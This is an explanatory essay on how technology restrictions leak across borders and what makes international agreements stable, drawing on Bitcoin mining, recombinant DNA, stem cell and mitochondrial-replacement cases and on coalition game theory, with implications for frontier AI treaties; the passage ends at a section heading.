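# How many countries must join for a technology slowdown to last: national bans, near-global agreements and frontier AI

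## What does it mean for a restriction to leak, and what would make it last?

A technology slowdown is an attempt to hold back work on a technology, usually because people think the work is dangerous or wrong. Governments can restrict the work by banning it, suspending it for a time (a moratorium), capping how much of it anyone may do, or refusing to fund it. A national restriction applies only inside one country's borders, so the work may continue or even grow elsewhere.

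China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a recent case of a restriction leaking. Miners run computers that process the digital currency's transactions, and they earn new coins for it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), whose data run to January 2022, the United States then led the world with 37.84 percent of mining power, and the worldwide total was recovering. Enough miners had gone underground in China to make it a major hub again.

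At the other end of the range, the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological and toxin weapons. It has been in force since 26 March 1975. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states. Four more have signed but not ratified, and another four have never signed. The members include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

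The two cases differ in more than membership. Bitcoin mining, unlike a stockpile of anthrax, earns money every day, so comparing them cannot prove that broad membership makes a ban last. Estimating how much of the difference membership explains first requires a way to measure how much activity escapes a restriction.

### Leakage and the leakage rate

Leakage is restricted work that restarts or grows in places the restriction does not cover. Climate economists have done most to measure it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same fraction works for any activity:

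leakage rate = increase outside ÷ decrease inside

Suppose a country does 40 percent of the world's work on some technology and halts all of it. Companies and researchers abroad take up 60 percent of what stopped, which is 24 percent of the old world total, so the world total falls by 40 − 24 = 16 percent. If the restricting country's share is *s* and the leakage rate, here 60 percent, is *L*, the world total falls by *s*(1 − *L*). A country with a 20 percent share and a leakage rate of only 10 percent would reduce the world total slightly more, by 18 percent.

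The IPCC describes two ways that limits on carbon emissions can leak. Higher costs at home can push production to places with looser rules. And when the restricting countries burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, so other countries burn more. A ban on a technology could also leak in the second way. If one country stopped buying specialised machines or hiring specialists, both would get cheaper for everyone else.

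Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled 25 modelling studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. The modelled rates ran from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27. A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spread. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing, reports a median of about 3 percent and a mean of 14, with higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

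These percentages should not be applied to a research ban, because permit schemes make emitting more expensive but rarely halt anything, and a steelworks is harder to move than a research team. The finding about coverage is more useful. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, bringing another 10 percent of world emissions under a scheme lowered the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One of the modelling teams they reviewed found that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 percent to 3 percent if China, a very large country with a great deal of heavy industry, joined the European Union's effort.

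Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* distinguishes the leakage of emissions from the leakage of production or investment, which people often confuse. When a technology is restricted, the money, researchers and results can likewise move by different amounts.

### Time bought

The leakage rate is a poor measure for research, because someone only has to find a result once. Suppose a country that does 90 percent of the world's work on a technique stops, and none of its researchers move abroad. The leakage rate is zero and world effort has fallen by 90 percent, but a small foreign team already working on the technique will still find the result eventually. That team's work doesn't count as leakage, because work outside the country hasn't increased.

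For research, the better measure is how long the restriction delays the result, whoever reaches it first. If the leader would have reached it in January and the next team reaches it in October, the restriction has delayed it by nine months.

How long a leader can stop before the next actor catches up depends on how far behind that actor is and how fast it moves without a leader to copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, has found that Chinese systems have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The follower may need longer than its lag to catch a leader that stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, less remains to absorb, and the follower slows. In the paper's worked example, a follower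 six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both numbers from a published scenario and fitted the model to them, so the twelve months is an illustration, not a forecast. This result requires about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to come from the leader's discoveries. A follower that relies more on its own research catches up sooner.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this kind of solo restraint "burning a lead", and points out that the actor has only as much time as its lead gives it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks it is a bad mental habit to slide from "this delay can't be forever" to "this delay is worth nothing", since real delays are finite. The value of a nine-month delay depends on what people can do in that time.

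### Additive harm and weakest-link harm

Whether a leaky restriction is still worthwhile depends on how the harm builds up. Some harm is additive, meaning that it depends on the total amount everyone contributes. Greenhouse gases work this way, as do the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. A small country that stays outside an agreement then does little damage. Monaco could ignore every climate agreement and the atmosphere would hardly change. If the harm is additive, the 16 percent fall in the earlier example removes roughly 16 percent of the new harm.

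Some harms follow a weakest-link rule, meaning that any single actor can cause them for everyone. Even a small country that lets polio circulate can undo eradication for the rest of the world. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), distinguishes public goods by whether the amount everyone enjoys is the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest. The economist Scott Barrett later organised a book on global public goods along similar lines, with separate chapters for aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Dangerous research combines two of these rules, because the world's knowledge depends on the most successful laboratory, while its safety depends on the least restrained one.

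With weakest-link harm, the number to watch is the chance that anyone at all does the forbidden thing. Let *p* be the chance that a given outsider does it in a given year, *n* the number of outsiders and *t* the number of years. Then

chance that it happens at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p*, an outsider's chance of acting in a given year, is 2 percent, the probability that one outsider holds off for ten years is 0.98^10, or about 0.82. So there is an 18 percent chance that it acts at some point in the decade. Five such outsiders over ten years make fifty country-years. The probability that all five hold off throughout is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one acts is 64 percent.

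The formula multiplies the number of outsiders by the number of years, so five outsiders over ten years pose the same risk as one outsider over fifty. At 2 percent a year per outsider, the chance of a leak reaches 50 percent after about 34 country-years, which is 34 years with one outsider, 17 with two or roughly 7 with five.

The 2 percent is invented, and the formula treats every country and every year as independent, but governments watch each other. The 64 percent estimate is too high if all five hold back for the same reason, such as a shared fear of the technology, because they then behave more like one outsider. It is too low if each one suspects the others of starting.

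Well-meaning governments can also cause a restriction to leak. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. One judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the climate changes for all twenty. In their model every actor wants what is best for everyone, but each estimates the value of acting with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the errors, each actor has roughly a 16 percent chance of misjudging it as beneficial, and with only four actors the chance that at least one proceeds is about one half.

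### Why capable states matter more than signatures

The *n* in the formula counts only capable states, meaning those that could do the restricted work themselves within the period that matters. A capable state that stays outside an agreement is a holdout. If five holdouts remain, the figure stays at 64 percent even if a hundred countries with no means of doing the work sign. If one of the five joins and keeps its word, the figure drops to 55 percent.

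A state that joins still poses some risk, because it can cheat. Suppose one holdout has the usual 2 percent annual risk, and five capable parties each have a 0.2 percent annual risk of secretly breaking the agreement. Over ten years, the risk from the holdout alone is 18 percent, and the five parties raise the total to about 26 percent. On these numbers the agreement still reduces the risk a great deal, since the total would be about 70 percent if all six states stayed outside it.

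Membership counts don't show these differences. If Chad and Israel both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, its total would rise by two. UNODA estimates that Chad would owe $64 in dues and Israel $11,922. Dues follow national wealth and don't directly measure laboratory capacity, but they give a crude idea of how unequal two new members can be.

Nearly every country may still be worth recruiting to a ban on biological weapons, because many could develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit (2025) describes these weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction. Fewer countries could develop the most advanced AI models, which currently require huge numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore defines the likely membership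 of an AI treaty as all the states that could house frontier development.

Small states can also matter as havens, places that attract work restricted elsewhere, because a country with no laboratory of its own can host somebody else's. UNODA uses a version of this argument to recruit the remaining non-members, saying that wider membership leaves fewer places where bioterrorists can act with impunity. The argument is stronger when the work can move easily between countries.

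### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

Treaties have their own vocabulary, much of which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* collects.

- **Signing** a treaty that requires ratification does not yet bind a state to its terms, though the state must refrain in good faith from defeating the treaty's purpose, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains.
- **Ratifying** is the formal consent that makes a signatory a party, often after a vote in its parliament.
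- **Entry into force** is the moment the treaty starts to bind its parties, usually once a set number or kind of states have ratified.
- A **reservation** is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of some provision for itself.
- An **objection** is a formal refusal, either of another state's reservation or, under some treaties, of a new rule, which then does not bind the objector.
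- **Withdrawal** is a party's lawful exit, normally after a period of notice.

A country can sign a treaty and go decades without ratifying it. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria all signed the Biological Weapons Convention before it entered into force in 1975, and none has ratified it.

A demanding threshold for entry into force protects the first states to join, since the treaty does not bind them until the others are in. It also gives each required state a veto. Bostrom and colleagues observe that their model applies in reverse to such vetoes. If a treaty needs all ten named states, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, there is a 40 percent chance that it never takes effect.

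### Judging whether a restriction has lasted

Years in force, the simplest test of a restriction, can be badly misleading because they show only that the legal text survived. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than half a century. Yet the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the Soviet Union maintained an enormous offensive programme after ratifying it, while serving as one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records.

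A second test compares activity under the restriction with activity before it. The comparison has to account for what would have happened anyway, because a ban on something nobody wants will last without changing what anyone does. Grace's list of technologies that caution seems to have held back includes biological weapons, but Grace adds that maybe they just aren't useful. The evidence that a restriction worked is stronger when people stopped despite strong reasons to continue.

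The third test is known violations, but the number found depends on how hard anyone looks, so a clean record is weaker evidence under a treaty without inspectors than under one with them. The fourth test is exits. Again, which states leave matters more than how many, because the departure of one capable state may end a restriction that would survive the loss of thirty others. The theory of stable coalitions is about whether members have any reason to stay.

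All four tests need a target length. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI expect the agreement to end, because a permanent limit would give up the technology's benefits. One plan that Gan examines would have the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. That pause would count as lasting if it held for all five years and then ended as planned.

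## What happens when one country restricts a technology alone?

The usual objection to a national restriction is that the work will move abroad. Some work did move in four well-known cases, but the amount ranged from a large part of a worldwide industry to a single frozen embryo. Bitcoin miners left China, and American work on insulin genes, embryonic stem cells and human eggs moved to Europe, Asia or Mexico.

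### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest of the four to AI, since it also needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is probably easier to move abroad than AI, because a coin is worth the same wherever it is mined and a mining machine can work alone, while training a frontier model takes thousands of linked chips.

China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling when the government banned it in June 2021. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* describes a steady decline from April 2020 to April 2021, as institutional investors in North America became more prominent. China still had about 46 percent in April 2021, according to the Cambridge data. After the ban, the hashrate, the combined computing power of all the world's miners, fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June (an exahash is a billion billion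 guesses at the puzzle that miners compete to solve). By 21 December it was back at 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

The United States gained the most capacity. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, American capacity grew from 43 exahashes per second in August 2021 to 71 in January 2022. More than half of it was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, where miners found fairly cheap power, space to rent and favorable laws. But the American share had already doubled in the first half of 2021, from 10.6 to 21.8 percent, so China's ban was not the only cause of the growth.

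Legal permission was not enough to make a country a good haven for the cryptocurrency miners who left China. Kazakhstan took in many of them and hosted 18 percent of the world's mining in August 2021. Its share fell to 13 percent by January 2022, as repeated power outages and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered operators. Mining in Russia shrank by about a third over the same period, despite the country's vast energy reserves and long border with China, while its central bank was lobbying to outlaw the industry.

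The American figures also imply a worldwide total of about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. A year later, miners outside China reached roughly 148, so other countries had made up for all of China's earlier contribution within seven months of the ban. This doesn't give a leakage rate, because mining was growing anyway and nobody knows how large it would have become without the ban.

The reported location of miners is also unreliable. China's recorded share of mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22 percent in September. Cambridge's researchers doubt that anyone could build so many hidden sites in a month. They infer locations from the internet connections that mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) report, and miners can disguise their location by routing their connection through another country. Cambridge's map shows persistent mining in Germany and Ireland,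 where the researchers know of no meaningful activity. More likely, many Chinese miners never stopped, hid their location over the summer by using foreign connections, and later felt safe enough to use local ones. If so, some of the growth that the map recorded abroad that summer was mining in China.

Covert bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the 2021 ban. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* puts China's share of global mining at 14 percent at the end of October 2025, the third largest, and attributes the rebound to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces. The share of revenue that Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned in China rose from 2.8 percent in 2022 to 30.3 percent in 2024, according to Spirkovski's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Bitcoinist's *China’s Bitcoin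 Mining Isn’t Dead* puts Chinese mining at about 145 exahashes per second, three quarters of the world total in December 2021.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining changed where mining happens but had very little effect on the world total. Four years later, China's share was less than a third of what it had been just before the ban. Beijing had cited energy conservation as one of its reasons, but Cambridge's researchers point to work suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

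### The insulin experiment at Porton Down

In the 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Many worried about the risks, and they observed a voluntary moratorium until the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military biowarfare laboratory.

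Manufacturers then extracted insulin from cattle and pigs, and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted bacteria to make the human form. The rules allowed the group to work with rat genes. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that Gilbert had borrowed a P3 laboratory at MIT for a year while Harvard finished its own, and that in July the group had produced a bacterial strain that made rat proinsulin, a modified form of insulin. Work with natural human genes required a P4 laboratory, which hardly any civilian scientists could get into.

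That summer Gilbert and three colleagues went to Porton Down, the British military research centre, for a month. Biogen, a new biotechnology company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip (Stern 1995, *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*). Gilbert later recalled that they flew over with "a laboratory in a kit" (DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*). The attempt failed because a trace of dried rat DNA on a piece of equipment had mixed with the human material. After weeks of work, the team found it had the code for rat insulin, which it had already cloned. The month was too short to start again, and they planned another attempt for January (Chira 1978, *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*).

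Gilbert's account suggests that the team made the trip because they could not get access to a P4 laboratory at home, and not simply because British rules were less stringent, as Chira wrote. The Porton Down laboratory was a P4, where the team changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready. The rules were a little looser in France, where the drug company Eli Lilly sent Axel Ullrich, a researcher from the University of California, San Francisco, to work on the human gene that same summer. Ullrich's materials also became contaminated on the journey.

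Scientists working for Genentech, a small Californian company, beat both groups on 24 August 1978, when they got bacteria to make human insulin. They could stay in the state, cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco, because they had built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue, and the American rules did not cover synthetic genes.

The move abroad was small and expensive, and it produced nothing. Most of the Harvard laboratory's other projects, and its rat experiments, stayed in Massachusetts. The restriction still failed to delay the result, because it applied to the source of the DNA and a rival, Genentech, had found another source. A government that counted only the laboratories that left the country would have missed this. Stern thinks that if the Porton Down experiment had worked, Gilbert's team might have matched Genentech at roughly the same time,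 though with a method much further from a product.

### Federal money for stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and in 1998 a group in Wisconsin first grew human ones in the laboratory. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, which many Americans object to. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on lines of cells that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not limit funding by companies, charities or states. Scientists who took federal money and also worked on the newer lines had to run two physically separate laboratories.

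Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, looked for every paper published up to the end of 2004 that had used or derived human embryonic stem cells, and found 132. Papers from outside the United States had pulled well ahead of American ones after 2002, a statistically significant difference. Yet American institutions were still joining the field at about the same pace as before. Of the 50 organisations that published their first paper in 2004, 21 were American, as were 11 of the 24 newcomers in 2003.

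In the same data, the policy had directly excluded little of the research. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived lines that federal money could not support, and researchers abroad or in international teams did much of that work. Two thirds of all the papers used at least one line from Wisconsin. The materials spread far more easily than the scientists because foreign groups could buy American cells.

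In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to estimate how much larger an American share might have been expected by comparing stem cell research with another field. They counted the papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, separating American from foreign authors. They did the same for about 50 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that no new policy affected. If American stem cell research had kept up with its foreign rivals as well as American research on RNA interference had, the policy would have made no visible difference.

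US restrictions on stem cell research had a large effect at first. American stem cell output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level over the whole period to 2007. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Output first fell in 2001, before the policy could have had much effect on published work, which suggests that uncertainty after the 2000 election caused part of the drop. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* summarises a similar comparison, in which Americans wrote 36 percent of the stem cell papers but 46 or 47 percent of those in the comparison fields, while the United Kingdom did better in stem cells than in molecular biology as a whole.

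None of this evidence measures leakage directly. Furman and colleagues compare American output with foreign output, so a paper that moved from Boston to London would widen the gap twice, by lowering the American count and raising the foreign one. They also say they could not estimate how the American policy affected any other single country. Some of the missing American papers may have appeared abroad, and scientists may never have written the others. Neither study counts people who emigrated.

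Most of the recovery came from inside the United States. Researchers at the top 25 universities were almost back to normal from 2004, while those at other American institutions recovered only in part. Private donations seem to explain the difference. Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million by 2006, whereas less wealthy universities depended more on federal grants. State governments also promised funds, but New Jersey, the first to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005, after the rebound had begun.

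American scientists could also work with foreign partners. Israel, Singapore, Sweden and the United Kingdom all had permissive rules, so an American could leave the forbidden step to a partner there. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dropped in 2001 but did not fall further, while papers by American authors alone fell much more. But few foreign laboratories knew how to isolate embryonic stem cells and keep them alive, and even the permissive countries spent little compared with the limited funding available in the United States. If the United States had banned private as well as public research, scientists could not have turned to private donors, and more of them might have moved abroad.

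### An embryo goes to Mexico

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a small amount of DNA that children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause Leigh syndrome, a disease that is often fatal in childhood. In one form of mitochondrial replacement, doctors take the chromosomes out of the mother's egg, put them into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes they have removed, and fertilise that egg. On 6 April 2016 a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome gave birth to the first baby from this procedure. John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, led the team.

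When the news broke that September, Zhang explained the choice of Mexico by saying that "there are no rules" there. Many people thought the whole procedure had happened in Mexico, including the two lawyers who first examined its legality. In *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) argued that Mexico did have a relevant rule, which permits research on assisted fertilisation only to treat sterility that nothing else can solve. The mother was fertile, so on their reading the team had broken it. Zhang and colleagues (2017) then reported in *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* that they had manipulated the eggs in New York and shipped one frozen embryo to their affiliated clinic in Guadalajara for transfer to the mother. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano now note this in a correction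 to their article.

According to Gizmodo, the work was split between the two countries to get around their rules, because American law stood in the way of implanting such an embryo and Mexican rules made it hard to create one there. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2017) wrote to Zhang that the embryo counted as a drug and a biological product, that the clinic had no permission to test it in people, and that the export had met none of the legal exemptions.

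In December 2015, Congress first passed a measure that stops the FDA from accepting any application to test embryos with heritable genetic changes. Accounts of the case often mention this measure, but it can't have caused the trip. The baby was born in early April 2016, so the embryo must have been transferred well before December. The older requirement to get the FDA's permission was already an obstacle.

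Frozen embryos are easy to transport, and Zhang's business already had branches in Mexico, so it was easy to move part of the work there. The laboratory stayed in New York, where the FDA could reach it. In April 2016 Zhang had promised not to use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad without permission. By the summer of 2017 Zhang's new company was marketing it anyway, for up to $100,000, and the FDA objected in a letter.

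Mexico also became less friendly to the technique, as conservative politicians used the birth to argue for amendments, already before its Congress, that would ban the creation of genetically modified embryos and restrict much of fertility medicine. In Europe, a Spanish company has since partnered with a Greek institute because Spain does not permit the technique, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Birth expected in mitochondrial donation for infertility trial*. Companies hoping to edit embryos' genes have also looked for permissive countries. The number of births remains small. A researcher cited by Science Media Centre Spain counts eight infants from the United Kingdom's licensed programme and seven live births from a separate trial in infertile patients.

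### How much of the work relocates?

We can check these stories against carbon pricing, where economists have estimated leakage hundreds of times. In 2014 Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found that most lay between 5 and 25 percent, with a mean of 14. Chen and colleagues' collection has a higher mean, 27 percent, but even at that rate, 73 of every 100 tonnes a country cuts are not offset by higher emissions elsewhere. A carbon price is gentler than a ban, but relocation is probably not automatic under a ban either, because power stations, customers and trained staff keep many emitters where they are.

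Bitcoin miners have few such ties, and their case best fits the claim that a national ban merely moves work abroad, though much of the mining stayed in China illegally. Stem cell research fits the claim poorly. American research fell sharply for about three years and then recovered, mainly with American money, although the foreign share of the field grew in the meantime. Gilbert moved his work abroad for only a month, and the mitochondrial team moved only the last step.

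Whether a restriction works also depends on what the government wants from it. The Bush administration's policy kept federal money away from new embryonic stem cell lines, even while Harvard funded such research privately. China wanted to end Bitcoin mining on its own territory and eliminated perhaps two thirds of it. A government that thinks a technology endangers everyone needs to slow it worldwide, because a result in Guadalajara or Texas is as bad as one at home. The insulin rules caused no worldwide delay, and the mining ban caused a delay of a few months.

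But people remember these four cases because the work escaped the restrictions. A biologist in Ohio who read the stem cell rules in 2002 and chose another subject would not have made the newspapers. The lasting shortfall at less wealthy universities suggests there were many such people. Austria, Ireland and Italy went further than the United States and barred scientists even from working on existing lines, yet none of those bans has a well-known case like Porton Down. Other governments have even copied some national bans.

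The cases where little work moved elsewhere are also a biased sample. Furman and colleagues note that the American states that banned stem cell work outright, such as Louisiana and South Dakota, were generally not in a strong position to do it. States with strong life sciences tended to permit the research, and several went on to fund it. Many restrictions may therefore have held only because there was no work to move elsewhere, which makes them weak evidence of what would happen if a leading country stopped.

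## Why do countries stay out of agreements that would benefit them all?

If work that one country restricts can continue abroad, the obvious remedy is for countries to restrict it together. But each country benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it joins them, and by joining it would lose money or a lead over its rivals. A country that takes the benefit and leaves the restraint to others is free-riding.

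Nobody can enforce a treaty between states the way courts enforce a contract between companies. Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, points out that the International Court of Justice cannot make a state defend itself or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its parties must prefer being in it to being out.

Economists use two conditions to test whether an agreement is stable. It has internal stability if no member would do better by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels. In the early 1990s, Carraro and Siniscalco applied the conditions to pollution treaties in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*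 and found that stable agreements exist but only a few countries join them.

### The three-country result

The standard example, which Barrett's report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out in full, has *N* identical countries. Restraint could mean tonnes of pollution not emitted or experiments not run. Each unit of restraint, whoever supplies it, is worth *b* to every country. A country that supplies *q* units pays (*c*/2)*q*², so each further unit costs it more than the last:

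payoff = *b* × (everyone's restraint) − (*c*/2)*q*²

An outsider adds restraint until the next unit would cost more than the *b* it is worth to that country alone. The next unit costs *cq*, so the outsider stops at *b*/*c*. The members of an agreement choose as if they were one country. With *k* members, a unit is worth *kb* to the group, so each member goes on to *kb*/*c*. Putting these choices into the payoff gives, in units of *b*²/*c*:

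member's payoff = *N* + *k*²/2 − *k*

outsider's payoff = *N* + *k*² − *k* − 1/2

Now suppose a member leaves. It cuts its restraint from *k* units to 1 (in units of *b*/*c*), which saves it (*k*² − 1)/2. It also loses something, because its own restraint falls by *k* − 1 and the remaining *k* − 1 members, with one country fewer to care about, each do one unit less. Total restraint falls by 2(*k* − 1). The net gain from leaving is

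(*k*² − 1)/2 − 2(*k* − 1) = (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2

Staying in pays only if this is zero or less, so the largest stable agreement has three members. At three, a member does equally well in or out. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the membership while the loss grows only in proportion to it, which is why large agreements fail. With ten countries the payoffs are:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | All ten together |
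|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 | – | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 | 185 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 39.5 | 347 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 | 500 |

If all ten countries cooperated fully, each would get a payoff of 50, more than five times what it gets with no agreement. But any one of them could then leave and get 81.5. Even in an agreement of four, each member gets 14 and could get 15.5 by leaving. The stable agreement has three members and achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

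The condition for staying doesn't depend on *b* or *c*. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation* that changing either one changes the cost and the benefit of membership by the same proportion, so the effects cancel. If the harm were ten times worse, the three members would do more, but a fourth country still wouldn't join.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, think free-riding is more like the game of chicken than the prisoners' dilemma people often compare it to. Nobody cooperates in a prisoners' dilemma, but some countries do cooperate on these agreements while the rest enjoy the results. Every country would rather enjoy the results without cooperating. The countries in the example are identical, so nothing in it determines which three will sign.

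Real treaties often have far more than three members, a mismatch that economists have called the "Paradox of International Agreements". This may be partly because large treaties tend to require little of their members. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions cuts for only 37 countries, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each choose its own target and doesn't make the target binding. Barrett observed that almost every country signed the 1992 biodiversity convention, and that this is equally consistent with full cooperation and with a treaty that only committed countries to what they would have done anyway.

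### How much depends on the assumptions

The limit of three countries depends on assumptions about costs and benefits. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, proved that it holds whenever each additional unit of restraint brings the same benefit and the cost of an additional unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost rises and then levels off, for instance because a cleaner technology becomes available, a stable agreement can have any number of members, even when the potential gains are large.

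One example resembles a ban more closely, because each country can restrain itself up to a fixed limit at a constant cost per unit. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that stops bears a cost of 6.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Six members would each bear a cost of 6.5 for a benefit of 6, so they wouldn't stop. Seven members would each gain 0.5. If one of the seven left, the other six would no longer stop, so all seven stay. The three outsiders get 7 each and have no reason to join. If stopping cost only 2.5, the agreement would shrink to three members, because three would be enough to make it worthwhile. In this example, the more it costs a country to stop, the more members the stable agreement has.

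Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat later. Suppose all ten countries cooperate and threaten to abandon the agreement for good if anyone breaks it. A country that cheats gets 90.5 in the first period, while the others still cooperate, and 9.5 in every period after that, instead of a steady 50. It gains nothing by cheating if it values the next period's payoff at least half as much as this one's. The FAO report shows that this threshold of one-half is the same for any number of countries. Harstad adds that cooperation is harder to sustain if the others may fail to notice the cheating, or if the punishment lasts only a short time.

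But the threat may not be believable, because once a country has cheated, all ten would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and the cheat knows this. If a treaty also has to survive the temptation to forgive, large agreements again hold only where there is little to gain. In one of Barrett's numerical examples, the largest number of countries that could sustain full cooperation rises from 67 to 102 as the gains from it fall by more than half. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached the same pessimistic conclusion with both the one-off and the repeated versions.

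Countries can sustain larger agreements if they consider how others would respond to their exit. In the basic example, a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay, but its exit might lead others to leave too. Harstad considers the case where countries can leave but not return. A group of four is unstable because one member can leave and the remaining three will stay. A member of a group of five therefore expects that if it left, another would follow and only three would remain. In the ten-country example, it would then get 15.5, compared with 17.5 for staying, so all five stay. The stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on, so eight of the ten countries could form a stable agreement and achieve about three quarters of the possible gain. If every country believed that a single exit would end the treaty, all ten would stay, because each would get 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving.

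Differences between countries make it easier to see who will join an agreement, because some gain more from it than others, but they do less than one might hope to make agreements larger. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) allowed for two types of country that suffer differently from pollution and found that stable agreements remained very small. Grabisch and colleagues describe another study in which large agreements did form, but only by including countries that contributed little restraint. Members might do better by paying reluctant countries to join.

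### When one country can spoil it for everyone

All these examples concern additive harm. Countries are less tempted to free-ride when the harm is weakest-link, meaning that any single actor can cause it for everyone, because a country that breaks the restriction also harms itself. A country that lets polio circulate, for example, exposes its own people to the disease.

Suppose each country that goes ahead with a dangerous technology gains 15 but has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every country loses 100. If all the others hold back, going ahead would add 20 to a country's own expected losses, so it holds back too. If one other country has gone ahead, the disaster may happen anyway, so a second country would add only 16 to its expected losses by joining, which is still enough to deter it. If two others have gone ahead, a third would add only 12.8, so it gains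 by joining them, and so does every country after it.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a weakest-link agreement may be easier both to keep and to lose. Every country is content to stay in as long as it trusts the rest, and the agreement survives one holdout but collapses with two. In the additive example, an outsider chose the same level of restraint whatever the others did. A country that thinks the danger is half as great would go ahead even if everyone else held back. This is how one mistaken government in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's example cooled the planet for all twenty.

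Economists call this a coordination problem, in which countries have to settle on one of two stable outcomes and all prefer the same one. A known danger threshold can create the same problem even when harm is additive below it. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if the net benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is high enough, the prospect of it can enforce an agreement.

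### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger line

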